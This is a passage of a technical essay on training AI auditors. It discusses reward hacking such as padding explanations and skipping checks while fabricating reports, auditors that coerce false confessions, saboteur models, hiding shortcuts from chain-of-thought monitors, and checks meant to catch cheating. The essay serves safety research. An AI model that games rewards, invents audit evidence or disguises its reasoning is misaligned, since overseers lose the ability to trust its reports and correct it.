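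The model in Google's run learned to leave things out, which is different from inventing checks. But an auditor could easily learn to leave things out too. If training penalises it for writing "I'll skip this file", the simplest response is to skip the file and not write the sentence.

### Training on an exact measure of the process

The penalty in Google's run was a poor measure of what the model did, so the run doesn't show whether a perfect measure of the process would have avoided the problem. That is usually impossible to test because nobody has a perfect measure, but in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) constructed a task that has one.

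The task concerns programs that allow or block an AI agent's tool calls by applying an ordered list of rules to ten features of each call, including the tool, the user's role and any earlier violations. A language model receives the rules, one case and the decision, and explains the decision in two to four sentences. There are only 124,416 possible cases, so a computer can go through all of them and find exactly which features settled the decision. A set of features is *sufficient* if fixing their values keeps the decision the same whatever the other features are. A sufficient set is a *minimal sufficient reason* if removing any feature makes it insufficient.

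The exact reward is based on two quantities. *Precision* is the share of the cited features that belong to some minimal sufficient reason, and *recall* is how much of a minimal sufficient reason the explanation cites. The reward combines them into an F1 score, with deductions for excessive length or for stating the wrong decision. In one example, a model explained why a program had blocked an email by citing eight features, of which only three mattered. Its precision was 3/8 = 0.375, and with a recall of 1 the F1 score is

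2 × 0.375 × 1 / (0.375 + 1) ≈ 0.55.

A simpler reward would measure only whether the cited features are sufficient. The same explanation gets a perfect 1.00 under that reward, because adding irrelevant features never makes a sufficient set insufficient.

Arunkumar and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, for 150 steps on the exact reward and on several flawed versions of it. They then scored every resulting model with the exact measure on 96 cases from four programs not used in training. The model scored 0.731 before this training. Where a table cell has two numbers, they come from separate runs.

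| Reward used in training | What is wrong with it | True score afterwards | Features cited, early and late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Nothing | 0.838, 0.905 | 5.3 → 3.9, 4.0 → 3.8 |
| Sufficiency | Ignores irrelevant citations | 0.667, 0.639 | 6.0 → 7.5, 5.1 → 8.6 |
| Recall only | Ignores irrelevant citations | 0.692 | 6.1 → 7.4 |
| Decision only | Ignores the reasons | 0.714 | 6.2 → 4.6 |
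| Random errors | Misreads each feature 15% of the time | 0.678, 0.648 | 5.8 → 4.3, 3.9 → 4.5 |
| Outdated rules | Lacks one of the program's rules | 0.875, 0.840 | 5.0 → 3.3, 4.1 → 4.5 |
| Language model as judge | May misread which features the text cites | 0.865 | 5.3 → 4.2 |

The model exploited the two rewards that ignored irrelevant citations by learning to mention nearly everything. In one of the sufficiency runs, it finished with 0.940 on the flawed reward and 0.667 on the true measure. The explanations didn't get longer, so counting words would not have revealed the padding. When trained on the exact reward, the model cited fewer features, and its average true score rose to 0.871. The padding therefore came from what those two rewards left out, not from process supervision by itself.

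Rewarding only the decision failed for a different reason. The prompt already stated the decision, so nearly every explanation got it right. In 137 of the 150 steps, all the attempts scored the same, so the model learned nothing. This is little evidence against rewarding verdicts in general. In the TIPS experiments, where the model had to work out the verdict itself, the same kind of reward taught it to find errors.

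### Testing a measure before training on it

Some of the flawed rewards did no harm, and Arunkumar and colleagues partly explain which ones. Before training, they wrote sample explanations of known quality and calculated each reward's *selection error*, the probability that it prefers the worse of two explanations, with ties counting as half. The reward for the decision alone had a selection error of 0.504, no better than a coin toss. The sufficiency reward had an error of 0.208 and the recall reward 0.132, but most versions with one rule missing had at most 0.042, including the two they report in detail.

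For the same amount of misranking during training, rewards that overestimated quality on average also did about 2.3 times as much damage as rewards that underestimated it (plausible range 1.7 to 7.3). Arunkumar and colleagues suggest that an overgenerous reward gives the model something to aim for, whereas an overly strict one mostly wastes good attempts. They recommend leaning towards strictness when a developer must choose.

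A developer could test an audit rubric in the same way, by collecting audits of known quality and checking whether the rubric ranks them correctly. The invented rubric from the previous section does badly without the two items that require a tester to intervene. On a clean successor, the checker and the performer both score six out of six, so the selection error for that pair is 0.5. The developer would discover this before spending anything on training.

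These results need some caution because the loss was smaller in ten further runs with other software, models and settings. The sufficiency reward left the model worse off than the exact one in all ten, clearly so in seven, but by between 0.017 and 0.096 points, compared with about 0.22 in the original experiment. Arunkumar and colleagues tested several explanations for the difference, but none accounted for it. They found that a weak model, Phi-3.5-mini, hardly exploited the reward until they gave it a better start, after which the loss rose from 0.017 to 0.087. This single comparison is slight evidence that a more capable auditor may do more damage with the same flawed rubric.

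The benefit of the exact reward was also narrow. On real access policies that the models had never seen, the versions trained on that reward scored 0.740 and 0.745, barely above the original model's 0.728. The padding carried over completely. The padder cited nearly every relevant feature, with a recall of 0.965, and had the highest overall score, 0.779, because on these policies the measure only lightly penalized citing almost everything. The differences in overall score were within the margin of error, but a developer choosing by that score would have picked the padder. An auditor that lists every conceivable fault in every report might look just as good.

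The language model judge had an easy task because it only had to recognise which features a text mentioned. Applying a rubric item such as "names the faults that this particular change could cause" requires research judgement, which the models in *TASTE* did poorly at.

Even the exact reward scores only what the model writes, so a lucky guess would earn full marks. It works because the model has the rules in front of it, and applying them is easier than guessing the right three features out of ten. In a successor audit, a program can check just as exactly whether a test ran and what it returned, but nobody can compute the complete list of reasons why a successor is sound or defective.

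### How the two rewards fail in an audit

Selection on results fails because nobody sees the skipped check. In the running example, skipping saves 3 points. An auditor that skips every check catches no defects, so a defect gets through in 2% of generations, compared with 0.2% for the careful auditor. If a missed defect reduces the score to zero and only the next generation counts, checking recovers 1.8 points on average, so the auditor still scores 1.2 points higher by skipping.

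Suppose the developer now adds 5 points for a report that describes a careful audit. An auditor that checks gets the 5 points, but so does one that skips the checks and makes the report up, so skipping still scores 1.2 points higher. The bonus only changes what an auditor that skips the checks writes in its report. Before, it gained nothing from a false report, so it might have said openly that it ran no tests. Now that admission would lose it 5 points.

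Rewarding reports can therefore be worse than ignoring them, because it doesn't improve the checking and makes the reports less reliable as evidence of it. This loss is limited, though, since the agents that Smyth and colleagues tested often falsely claimed to have done a complete review even without such a bonus. Some trained auditors also describe findings they never established.

By the same arithmetic, a small change in how points are awarded would repair the incentive. If 1.2 of the 5 points depend on evidence that only real checks can produce, an agent does as well by checking as by skipping the checks, and if more points depend on that evidence, it does better by checking.

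An auditor might still run the checks to earn those points and then ignore the results, as the performer does. But the performer has already given up 3 points to run the tests, so ignoring them saves almost nothing and loses the 1.8-point benefit of a careful audit. The two methods can therefore make up for each other's weaknesses, because process supervision rewards the auditor for running the tests and selection on results gives it a reason to act on them. This holds as long as acting on a failed test takes little extra work. If every failure means days of investigation, or a delay that lowers the lineage's score, the performer regains an advantage. The 1.8-point benefit also shrinks in proportion if defects are rarer or milder than in the example.

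### Rewarding evidence that others can reproduce

The most direct reply to the argument from records is to give credit only for what somebody else could confirm. An auditor that claimed to have tested long conversations would earn credit only if it supplied the conversations, the settings needed to run them again, and the successor's exact replies. For a defect, it would supply the shortest input that triggers it. A program can confirm such evidence without understanding the auditor's reasoning, which matters if the auditor knows more than its supervisor.

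If every reproducible test earns a point, an auditor can run thousands of trivial ones, much as Arunkumar and colleagues' model cited every feature. They recommend adding a precision term to rewards of this kind, so that irrelevant material lowers the score. In an audit, somebody then has to decide which tests are relevant, and this brings back part of the difficulty that reproducible evidence was meant to avoid. One partial answer is to count a test only if it fails on some successor with a planted defect and passes on the clean version.

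A developer can also make cheating easy to detect. Human inspectors and language models can both be unreliable at spotting reward hacking, so Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, built detectable hacks into a set of realistic terminal and coding tasks. A program can then identify when an agent uses one. For an audit, the developer could leave an old file of test results, with a few numbers altered, where the auditor will find it. An auditor whose report contains the altered numbers has copied them instead of running the tests. The trap catches only the shortcuts that the developer thought of, and an agent that recognises it might avoid that file and invent its results instead.

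### Leaving free reasoning unscored

The other reply is to keep the reasoning out of the reward. The auditor works out its ideas in a separate text that never affects its score, and the developer scores only the report and evidence it submits. Google's policy is not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning, and Dragan and Popa present the accidental penalty as an example of why.

An agent's unscored reasoning is useful because the agent has less incentive to disguise it. Suppose an auditing agent writes, "Nobody reruns the memory tests, so I'll report a pass." Penalizing that sentence would teach the agent to hide the shortcut. If the developer starts rerunning the memory tests instead, the agent loses its reason to take the shortcut, and its reasoning stays readable enough to reveal the next one.

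This rules out some forms of process supervision. Labelling each step of an auditor's reasoning as good or bad, as Lightman and colleagues' labellers did for maths, would put this kind of pressure on the text. A developer who wants to use the reasoning as evidence can still reward tool calls and their results. TIPS is an intermediate case because it doesn't score individual thoughts but still adjusts the reasoning along with the verdict.

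Not grading the reasoning also doesn't guarantee that it stays honest. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists several ways a developer might lose the ability to monitor a model through its reasoning. The developer can accidentally include the reasoning in what gets graded, as happened in Google's run. Some models may reason in internal states that nobody can read. And the same model writes both the reasoning and the graded answer, so habits it learns for one may affect the other. An auditor trained to write confident, tidy reports might start to reason in the same style, even if nobody scored its reasoning. The paper itself deals with another cause, a reward that fails to capture what the developer wanted.

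Models also differ in how well they can control what their reasoning looks like, and clean-looking reasoning is weaker evidence when a model has more of this control. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro has more of it than any current model, and that nobody knew this at its release because the benchmark that measures it didn't exist yet.

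## Training auditors on successors with known defects

Most of the experiments so far trained models to write code, solve maths problems or explain decisions. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained a model to audit other models. The auditor questions a target model over many turns, looks for behaviour the target's developers wouldn't want, and reports what it finds. The researchers planted many of the faults, so they knew what a good audit should find.

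### Two rewards that the auditor gamed

The auditor started as Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. Its first reward was a score for how concerning an investigation's findings looked, produced by Petri, an open-source tool in which one model probes another. The targets were ordinary production models. The second reward was binary, and each target had a hidden behaviour written into its system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation starts.

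Both rewards failed because the auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings or state conclusions it hadn't established. With the concern score, it often pressured its target into confessing, or the investigation broke down. With the binary reward, it became aggressive and manipulative.

A model's confession under pressure is poor evidence of a defect. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) adjusted the internal activity of target models to make them more honest, but the models often admitted to misalignment they didn't have, and auditors wasted time on false leads.

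### Comparing investigations and adding clean targets

Rosu and Wang next had a judge compare two investigations of the same target in the same scenario and reward the better one. This was harder to game, plausibly because an absolute score can rise with every alarming claim, whereas a judge who sees two accounts can notice that one has much less evidence behind it.

They also mixed in targets with no planted behaviour, which proved necessary to keep false alarms low. In the best version, these made up half of each training batch. After three passes through the training data, the auditor scored 72.7 for audit quality, compared with 68.0 for Claude Opus 4.6, a much more capable model than the auditor was before training. The auditor scored 99.6 for avoiding false positives, though an auditor that never reported anything would get a perfect score on that measure.

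The auditor's methods also changed. Rosu and Wang had a model summarise the strategy in each of 81,000 transcripts and sorted the summaries into 14 types. The best auditor had moved towards controlled experiments, varying the framing and the scenario and treating the target's answers as data. For instance, such an auditor might look for a hidden loyalty to one country by asking for the same policy advice about several countries and comparing the answers, without demanding that the target admit to a bias.

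Realism rose from 4.6 to 14.0, slightly above Opus 4.6's 13.1, although training did not reward it directly. Realism matters because a target that recognises an audit may behave well until the audit is over. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) show a judge an audit transcript next to a real one and count how often the judge mistakes the audit for the real one. If Rosu and Wang's score works the same way, 14 is still far below 50, the score expected if the judge couldn't tell the two apart. Training may not be the best way to close the gap. When Kissane and colleagues gave an untrained auditor real system prompts, tools and code, its realism rate on one set of coding audits rose from 4.6% to 32.8%.

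### Results or investigations

The concern score depends only on the investigation. Nobody knew whether the production models had a defect, so an alarming conversation scored well either way. This is a weak form of process supervision, and it failed as we would expect from the argument from records.

The binary reward looks like a reward for results, similar to the one that taught models to find errors in maths, but it failed here. Rosu and Wang's web report doesn't specify what earned the reward, so there are at least two possible explanations. If every target had a planted behaviour, the auditor risked nothing by claiming to have found one. And if a judge decided whether the auditor had succeeded, a confident story might have persuaded the judge.

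The comparison is closer to process supervision, because the judge weighs one investigation against another. But the report doesn't specify whether the judge also knew which behaviour the researchers had planted. If it did, the reward combined a correct finding with the way the auditor had reached it. Otherwise, the judge was ranking investigations by how convincing they looked, and the good results would be more surprising. The experiment is therefore evidence that training can improve an auditor a great deal, but not evidence of which kind of reward caused the improvement.

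### Why planted defects help

With natural defects at a rate of 2%, telling the careful auditor of the running example from the careless one took about 310 generations of each. Suppose the developer instead plants a defect in half of the successors, and that both auditors accept every clean one. The careful auditor, which catches 90% of defects, gets the verdict right in

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1 = 95%

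of cases. The careless one, which catches 10%, gets it right in

0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 1 = 55%.

The variances of a single case are 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475 and 0.55 × 0.45 = 0.2475, which add up to 0.295. By the same rule of two standard errors, the difference of 0.4 stands out from chance when

0.4 > 2 × √(0.295 / *n*), which means *n* > 4 × 0.295 / 0.4² ≈ 7.4.

About 8 cases for each auditor are enough, or about 15 for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The formula is rough for such small numbers, but the number of cases needed falls about fortyfold, and the developer can run them all in an afternoon instead of waiting for defects to turn up. If the careful auditor also rejects 5% of clean successors, each auditor needs about 9 cases instead of 8.

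Planting a defect in every successor would separate these two auditors even faster, but an auditor that rejected everything would then get a perfect score. Real models can come close to this. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) tested twelve models on 114 chip designs, each in a faulty and a correct version. GPT-4.1 missed only 1.8% of the faulty versions and Claude Haiku 5.5 missed 3.5%, so a test using only faulty designs would favour GPT-4.1. But GPT-4.1 also rejected 58.8% of the correct versions, while Haiku 5.5 rejected 1.8%. Subtracting false alarms from catches, as before, gives GPT-4.1 a score of about 39 and Haiku 5.5 a score of about 95.

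An auditor can also correctly reject a design for the wrong reasons. Llama 3.3 70B flagged 74% of the faulty designs but explained the actual fault in only 41% of them. A developer who plants a defect knows where it is, and can give credit only when the auditor names it.

### How much the transfer shows

Rosu and Wang report that their auditor also did well on harder targets from AuditBench while working in different software, though their web report gives no figure. Sheshadri and colleagues built AuditBench's 56 targets by training 14 hidden behaviours into language models, such as flattering the user or inventing citations, and then training the models not to confess. Because the behaviours are in the models' weights and not in a prompt, an auditor that had only learned to get a target to recite its instructions would have done poorly. The transfer is therefore good evidence of a general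 skill at investigating models.

It is weaker evidence of a habit. In Sheshadri and colleagues' scoring, an auditor ends its investigation with ten predictions and succeeds if any of them is right. An auditor that knew the list of 14 behaviours could name ten at random and succeed 71% of the time (10/14) without asking any questions. The best combination of auditor and tools in their study managed 58%. Nothing suggests that any auditor worked this way, but the score would not show it if one had. All 56 targets also have a planted behaviour, so the score does not penalise false alarms.

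Success also depended heavily on how the targets were trained. Auditors succeeded 51% of the time on average with targets that had learned their bad behaviour from documents describing it and had received the milder of two kinds of training against confessing. They succeeded 22% of the time with targets that had learned from example conversations and had received the stricter kind. Tools that helped auditors with the easier targets often made them do worse with the harder ones. Similarly, an auditor trained to find defects planted in one way could be much worse at finding defects that arise in another.

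Most importantly, the agent can recognise every one of these tests as an audit. To test for the habit, a developer would have to hide the audit inside other work. For example, it could put a defect into the checkpoint with the best scores, ask the agent to choose a checkpoint for the next round of training, and see whether the agent checks anything besides the scores.

Such an agent must also report what it finds. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage Anthropic's work, for instance by deleting data, and added two harmless versions for comparison. An automated auditor generated about 2,100 conversations. In its notes on single conversations it almost always flagged the sabotage, but in its overall reports and scores it singled out only one of the three saboteurs. A human researcher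 found all three within two hours by reading the conversations with the most worrying scores. The automated auditor had found the evidence but lost it while summarising, a failure that would have affected a reward for the final verdict but not a reward for each conversation.

### Auditors that spot the planting

An auditor trained on planted defects may learn to recognise signs of tampering instead of the defects themselves. Some of these signs are strong. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compares the internal activity of models before and after training on a single narrow behaviour, and reports that an agent with access to this comparison could identify what the training had been for, even from text unrelated to the behaviour. Ordinary training mixes many goals and should leave much fainter traces, so an auditor with such tools could do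 very well on planted defects and badly on natural ones.

More capable auditors are probably better at detecting tampering. For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI paid programmers to put subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT, and used the results to train critics. They also trained models to guess whether somebody had tampered with a piece of code. Small models did poorly, but performance improved smoothly with size.

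Planted bugs can also be too easy. Mahmud compared two kinds of bug in the same 42 chip designs. Reviewers missed 28 of 504 bugs that language models had made by accident, but only 9 of 504 made by changing a single operator. He suggests that a swapped operator stands out, while an accidental bug sits inside model-written code that looks right. *WitnessGym* (2026), however, judged its planted bugs realistic after matching 700 of them with 700 historical bugs from the same software projects and having two language models guess which were which. Planted bugs may therefore be too easy mainly when they are planted crudely.

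There are several ways to plant better defects. McAleese and colleagues asked their programmers to check that an existing critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts, which made the bugs noticeably subtler. In *BugPilot*, Sonwane, White and colleagues (2025) told coding agents to add a feature to a program and kept the cases where the agents broke something by accident. Models trained on 1,200 of these bugs did 2% better than models trained on 3,000 from other collections. A developer could similarly save the versions of a successor that went wrong in ordinary development. A developer can also alter the clean successors by a similar amount in harmless ways, so that signs of tampering no longer predict a defect.

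Training on planted bugs can help critics find natural ones, even when the planting is imperfect. The OpenAI critics, trained mostly on planted bugs, were better at catching natural bugs than a comparable model trained on ordinary ChatGPT data. Critics trained without planted bugs did much worse on both kinds, probably because people agreed less about which criticisms were good without a known bug to refer to. The OpenAI critics also examined answers that a human rater had called flawless, most of them unrelated to code. In 24% of the cases where a critic raised a problem, people agreed that it substantially lowered the answer's quality. A second rater working without a critic marked down only 6%. This comparison favours the critic because it counts only answers the critic had objected to.

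Developers can now plant defects in the kind of code that produces successors. In *BuggyMLE*, Wu, Qiang and colleagues (2026) had an agent insert bugs into 222 machine learning projects, from data loading to evaluation, creating over 6,600 faulty versions. By varying the number of bugs, they made tasks on which the best model's success rate ranged from 95% to 9%. A small model trained on such tasks also improved on ordinary software problems, from 24% to 33%. However, the model knew that the programs it was learning to repair were faulty, which made its task easier than an auditor's.

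### When the labels are wrong

A planted fault may be harmless. Mahmud found that in six of 120 designs, the "faulty" version worked correctly and had failed its test only because of quirks in the simulator. These six accounted for half of the bugs that the reviewers had seemed to miss. Training reviewers on these designs would have penalised correct answers. Wu and colleagues reduce this risk by checking which inserted changes lower a program's performance.

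The opposite error is harder to avoid, because a successor counted as clean may still have defects that nobody planted. When one of Treutlein and colleagues' harmless models acted as a monitor, it gave a clearly false report, and the human auditor counted this against it. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that auditors may find real problems that the models had from the start. A developer should therefore check whether a report is wrong before counting it as a false alarm, at least when the auditor supplies evidence that somebody can reproduce.

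### Where to spend expensive checks

When the defect is known, an auditor's verdict is easy to score, but it is harder to tell whether the auditor's work supports it. Rerunning the auditor's tests, or repeating the audit with the defect removed, could reveal a lucky guess or an invented result, but few developers could do this for every audit in training. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied the same problem in programming tasks. A weak check accepts any solution that passes certain tests, which the model can cheat by supplying its own test function. A strong check runs the real tests. Li and colleagues could use the strong check on about a third of the solutions that passed the weak one, and studied how to choose them.

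Their answer follows from how the training works, which compares attempts within a group, as TIPS and VeriGate do. If *k* of *K* attempts pass and the others all fail with the same reward, each passing attempt gets an adjustment of

√((*K* − 1)(*K* − *k*) / (*K* × *k*)).

In a group of 16 attempts, a single passing attempt gets an advantage of 3.75, while if 12 pass, each gets 0.56. A cheat that succeeds when almost all other attempts fail therefore has by far the greatest influence on the model, so a strong check is most useful on the groups with the fewest passes.

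The experiments started from a model that cheated on about a quarter of its attempts. The table shows how often it cheated in the last 10 of 40 further training steps, over three runs for each method of random selection.

| Solutions that got the strong check | Cheating at the end |
|---|---|
| None | 53% |
| Single solutions chosen at random | 46–56% |
| Whole groups chosen at random | 36–52% |
| Whole groups, fewest passes first | Near zero |

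The last method removed cheating within about ten steps in all three of its runs. It also used about half as many strong checks as the random methods, because the budget was a share of the passing solutions and fewer solutions passed as cheating stopped.

The size of the penalty mattered just as much. A passing solution earned 3.5 points and a failing one 0.5. If a caught cheat also gets 0.5, a group in which every pass was a cheat has 16 equal rewards, and the model learns nothing from it. Li and colleagues gave caught cheats −2.5, as far below a failure as a pass is above one, so that training pushed the model away from cheating as strongly as it would otherwise have pushed it towards cheating. When they checked the eight groups with the fewest passes at every step, the rate of cheating was 46% with a reward of 0.5 for caught cheats and 0.04% with −2.5. Even the targeted method failed when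 they could afford to check only a tenth of the passing solutions, but a fifth was enough.

### Correcting for the cheats nobody checked

Random checks can work too, if the developer uses them differently. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) begins by proving that some strong checks are unavoidable. Suppose a weak check has accepted 100 audits, half of them honest and half invented. Its records would be the same if the honest audits were the invented ones and vice versa, so no method that relies on those records alone can guarantee fewer invented audits without risking honest ones.

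Their remedy uses the cheats that strong checks do find. It computes the change to the model that would make those cheats less likely, then removes any part that would affect how fast the acceptance rate grows. All accepted work is either a cheat or correct, so if the acceptance rate is unaffected, any drop in accepted cheats is matched by an equal rise in correct work. For example, a model whose output is 50% accepted cheats and 30% correct work might move to 40% of each, with 80% accepted before and after.

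In the test, a model had to replace a string of digits according to rules, but the weak check looked only at the last two digits. The prompt contained a hint that was correct only in those two digits. Ordinary training taught the model to copy the hint. As a result, the weak check accepted 99.4% of its answers, but only 2.2% were correct. With the correction, 97.2% were correct when every accepted answer got a strong check, and 95.2% when a random quarter of them did.

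Li and colleagues' random checks failed because the penalty applied only to the cheats they caught, while training kept reinforcing the rest. When the researchers scaled up each correction to make up for the unchecked solutions, random checks nearly eliminated cheating on their second task, an arithmetic puzzle. But the scaled corrections were noisy, and the resulting models' accuracy on new problems was 6 to 12 percentage points lower than that of the model trained with targeted checks.

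### From coding tasks to auditors

For an auditor, the weak check would be whether it gives the correct verdict on a successor whose status the developer knows. A cheat would be a correct verdict that the auditor's own tests don't support. If only one of 16 audits reports a well-hidden defect, that audit is either the best one or a lucky guess. Training will strongly reinforce it either way, so it should get a strong check before the other audits do.

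Clean successors are a problem for this scheme, as they were for VeriGate. If all 16 audits correctly accept a clean successor, the group comes last in the queue, however many of them skipped the tests. Suppose a correct verdict earns 1 point, an audit caught cheating earns −1, and a strong check finds that eight of the 16 ran no tests. The group's average falls from 1 to 0, and training now favours the eight that ran them. A developer would need to set aside part of the budget to check such groups.

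Three other conditions would have to hold. The weak check must not reject correct work. Moya and colleagues' guarantee depends on this assumption, which fails whenever a supposedly clean successor has a real defect. The checked cheats must also resemble the unchecked ones closely enough for a correction to work on both. Finally, the pressure has to last, but Li and colleagues followed models of only 3 and 4 billion parameters for 40 steps, starting after cheating had already become common.

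The hardest requirement to meet is an accurate strong check. In both studies a program could determine the truth, but judging whether an auditor's tests support its verdict may take an expert. The check can make some mistakes and still be useful. Suppose a correct verdict earns 1 point, a wrong one 0 and a caught cheat −1. If the strong check wrongly condemns an honest finding with probability *q*, that finding still earns 1 − 2*q* on average, which is more than missing the defect earns if *q* is below a half. By the same arithmetic, cheating earns less than missing the defect if the check catches more than half of the cheats. But this assumes that the mistakes are random. If the strong check always overlooks one kind of invented test, the auditor can learn to invent that kind, and the check will wrongly confirm its audits as sound every time.
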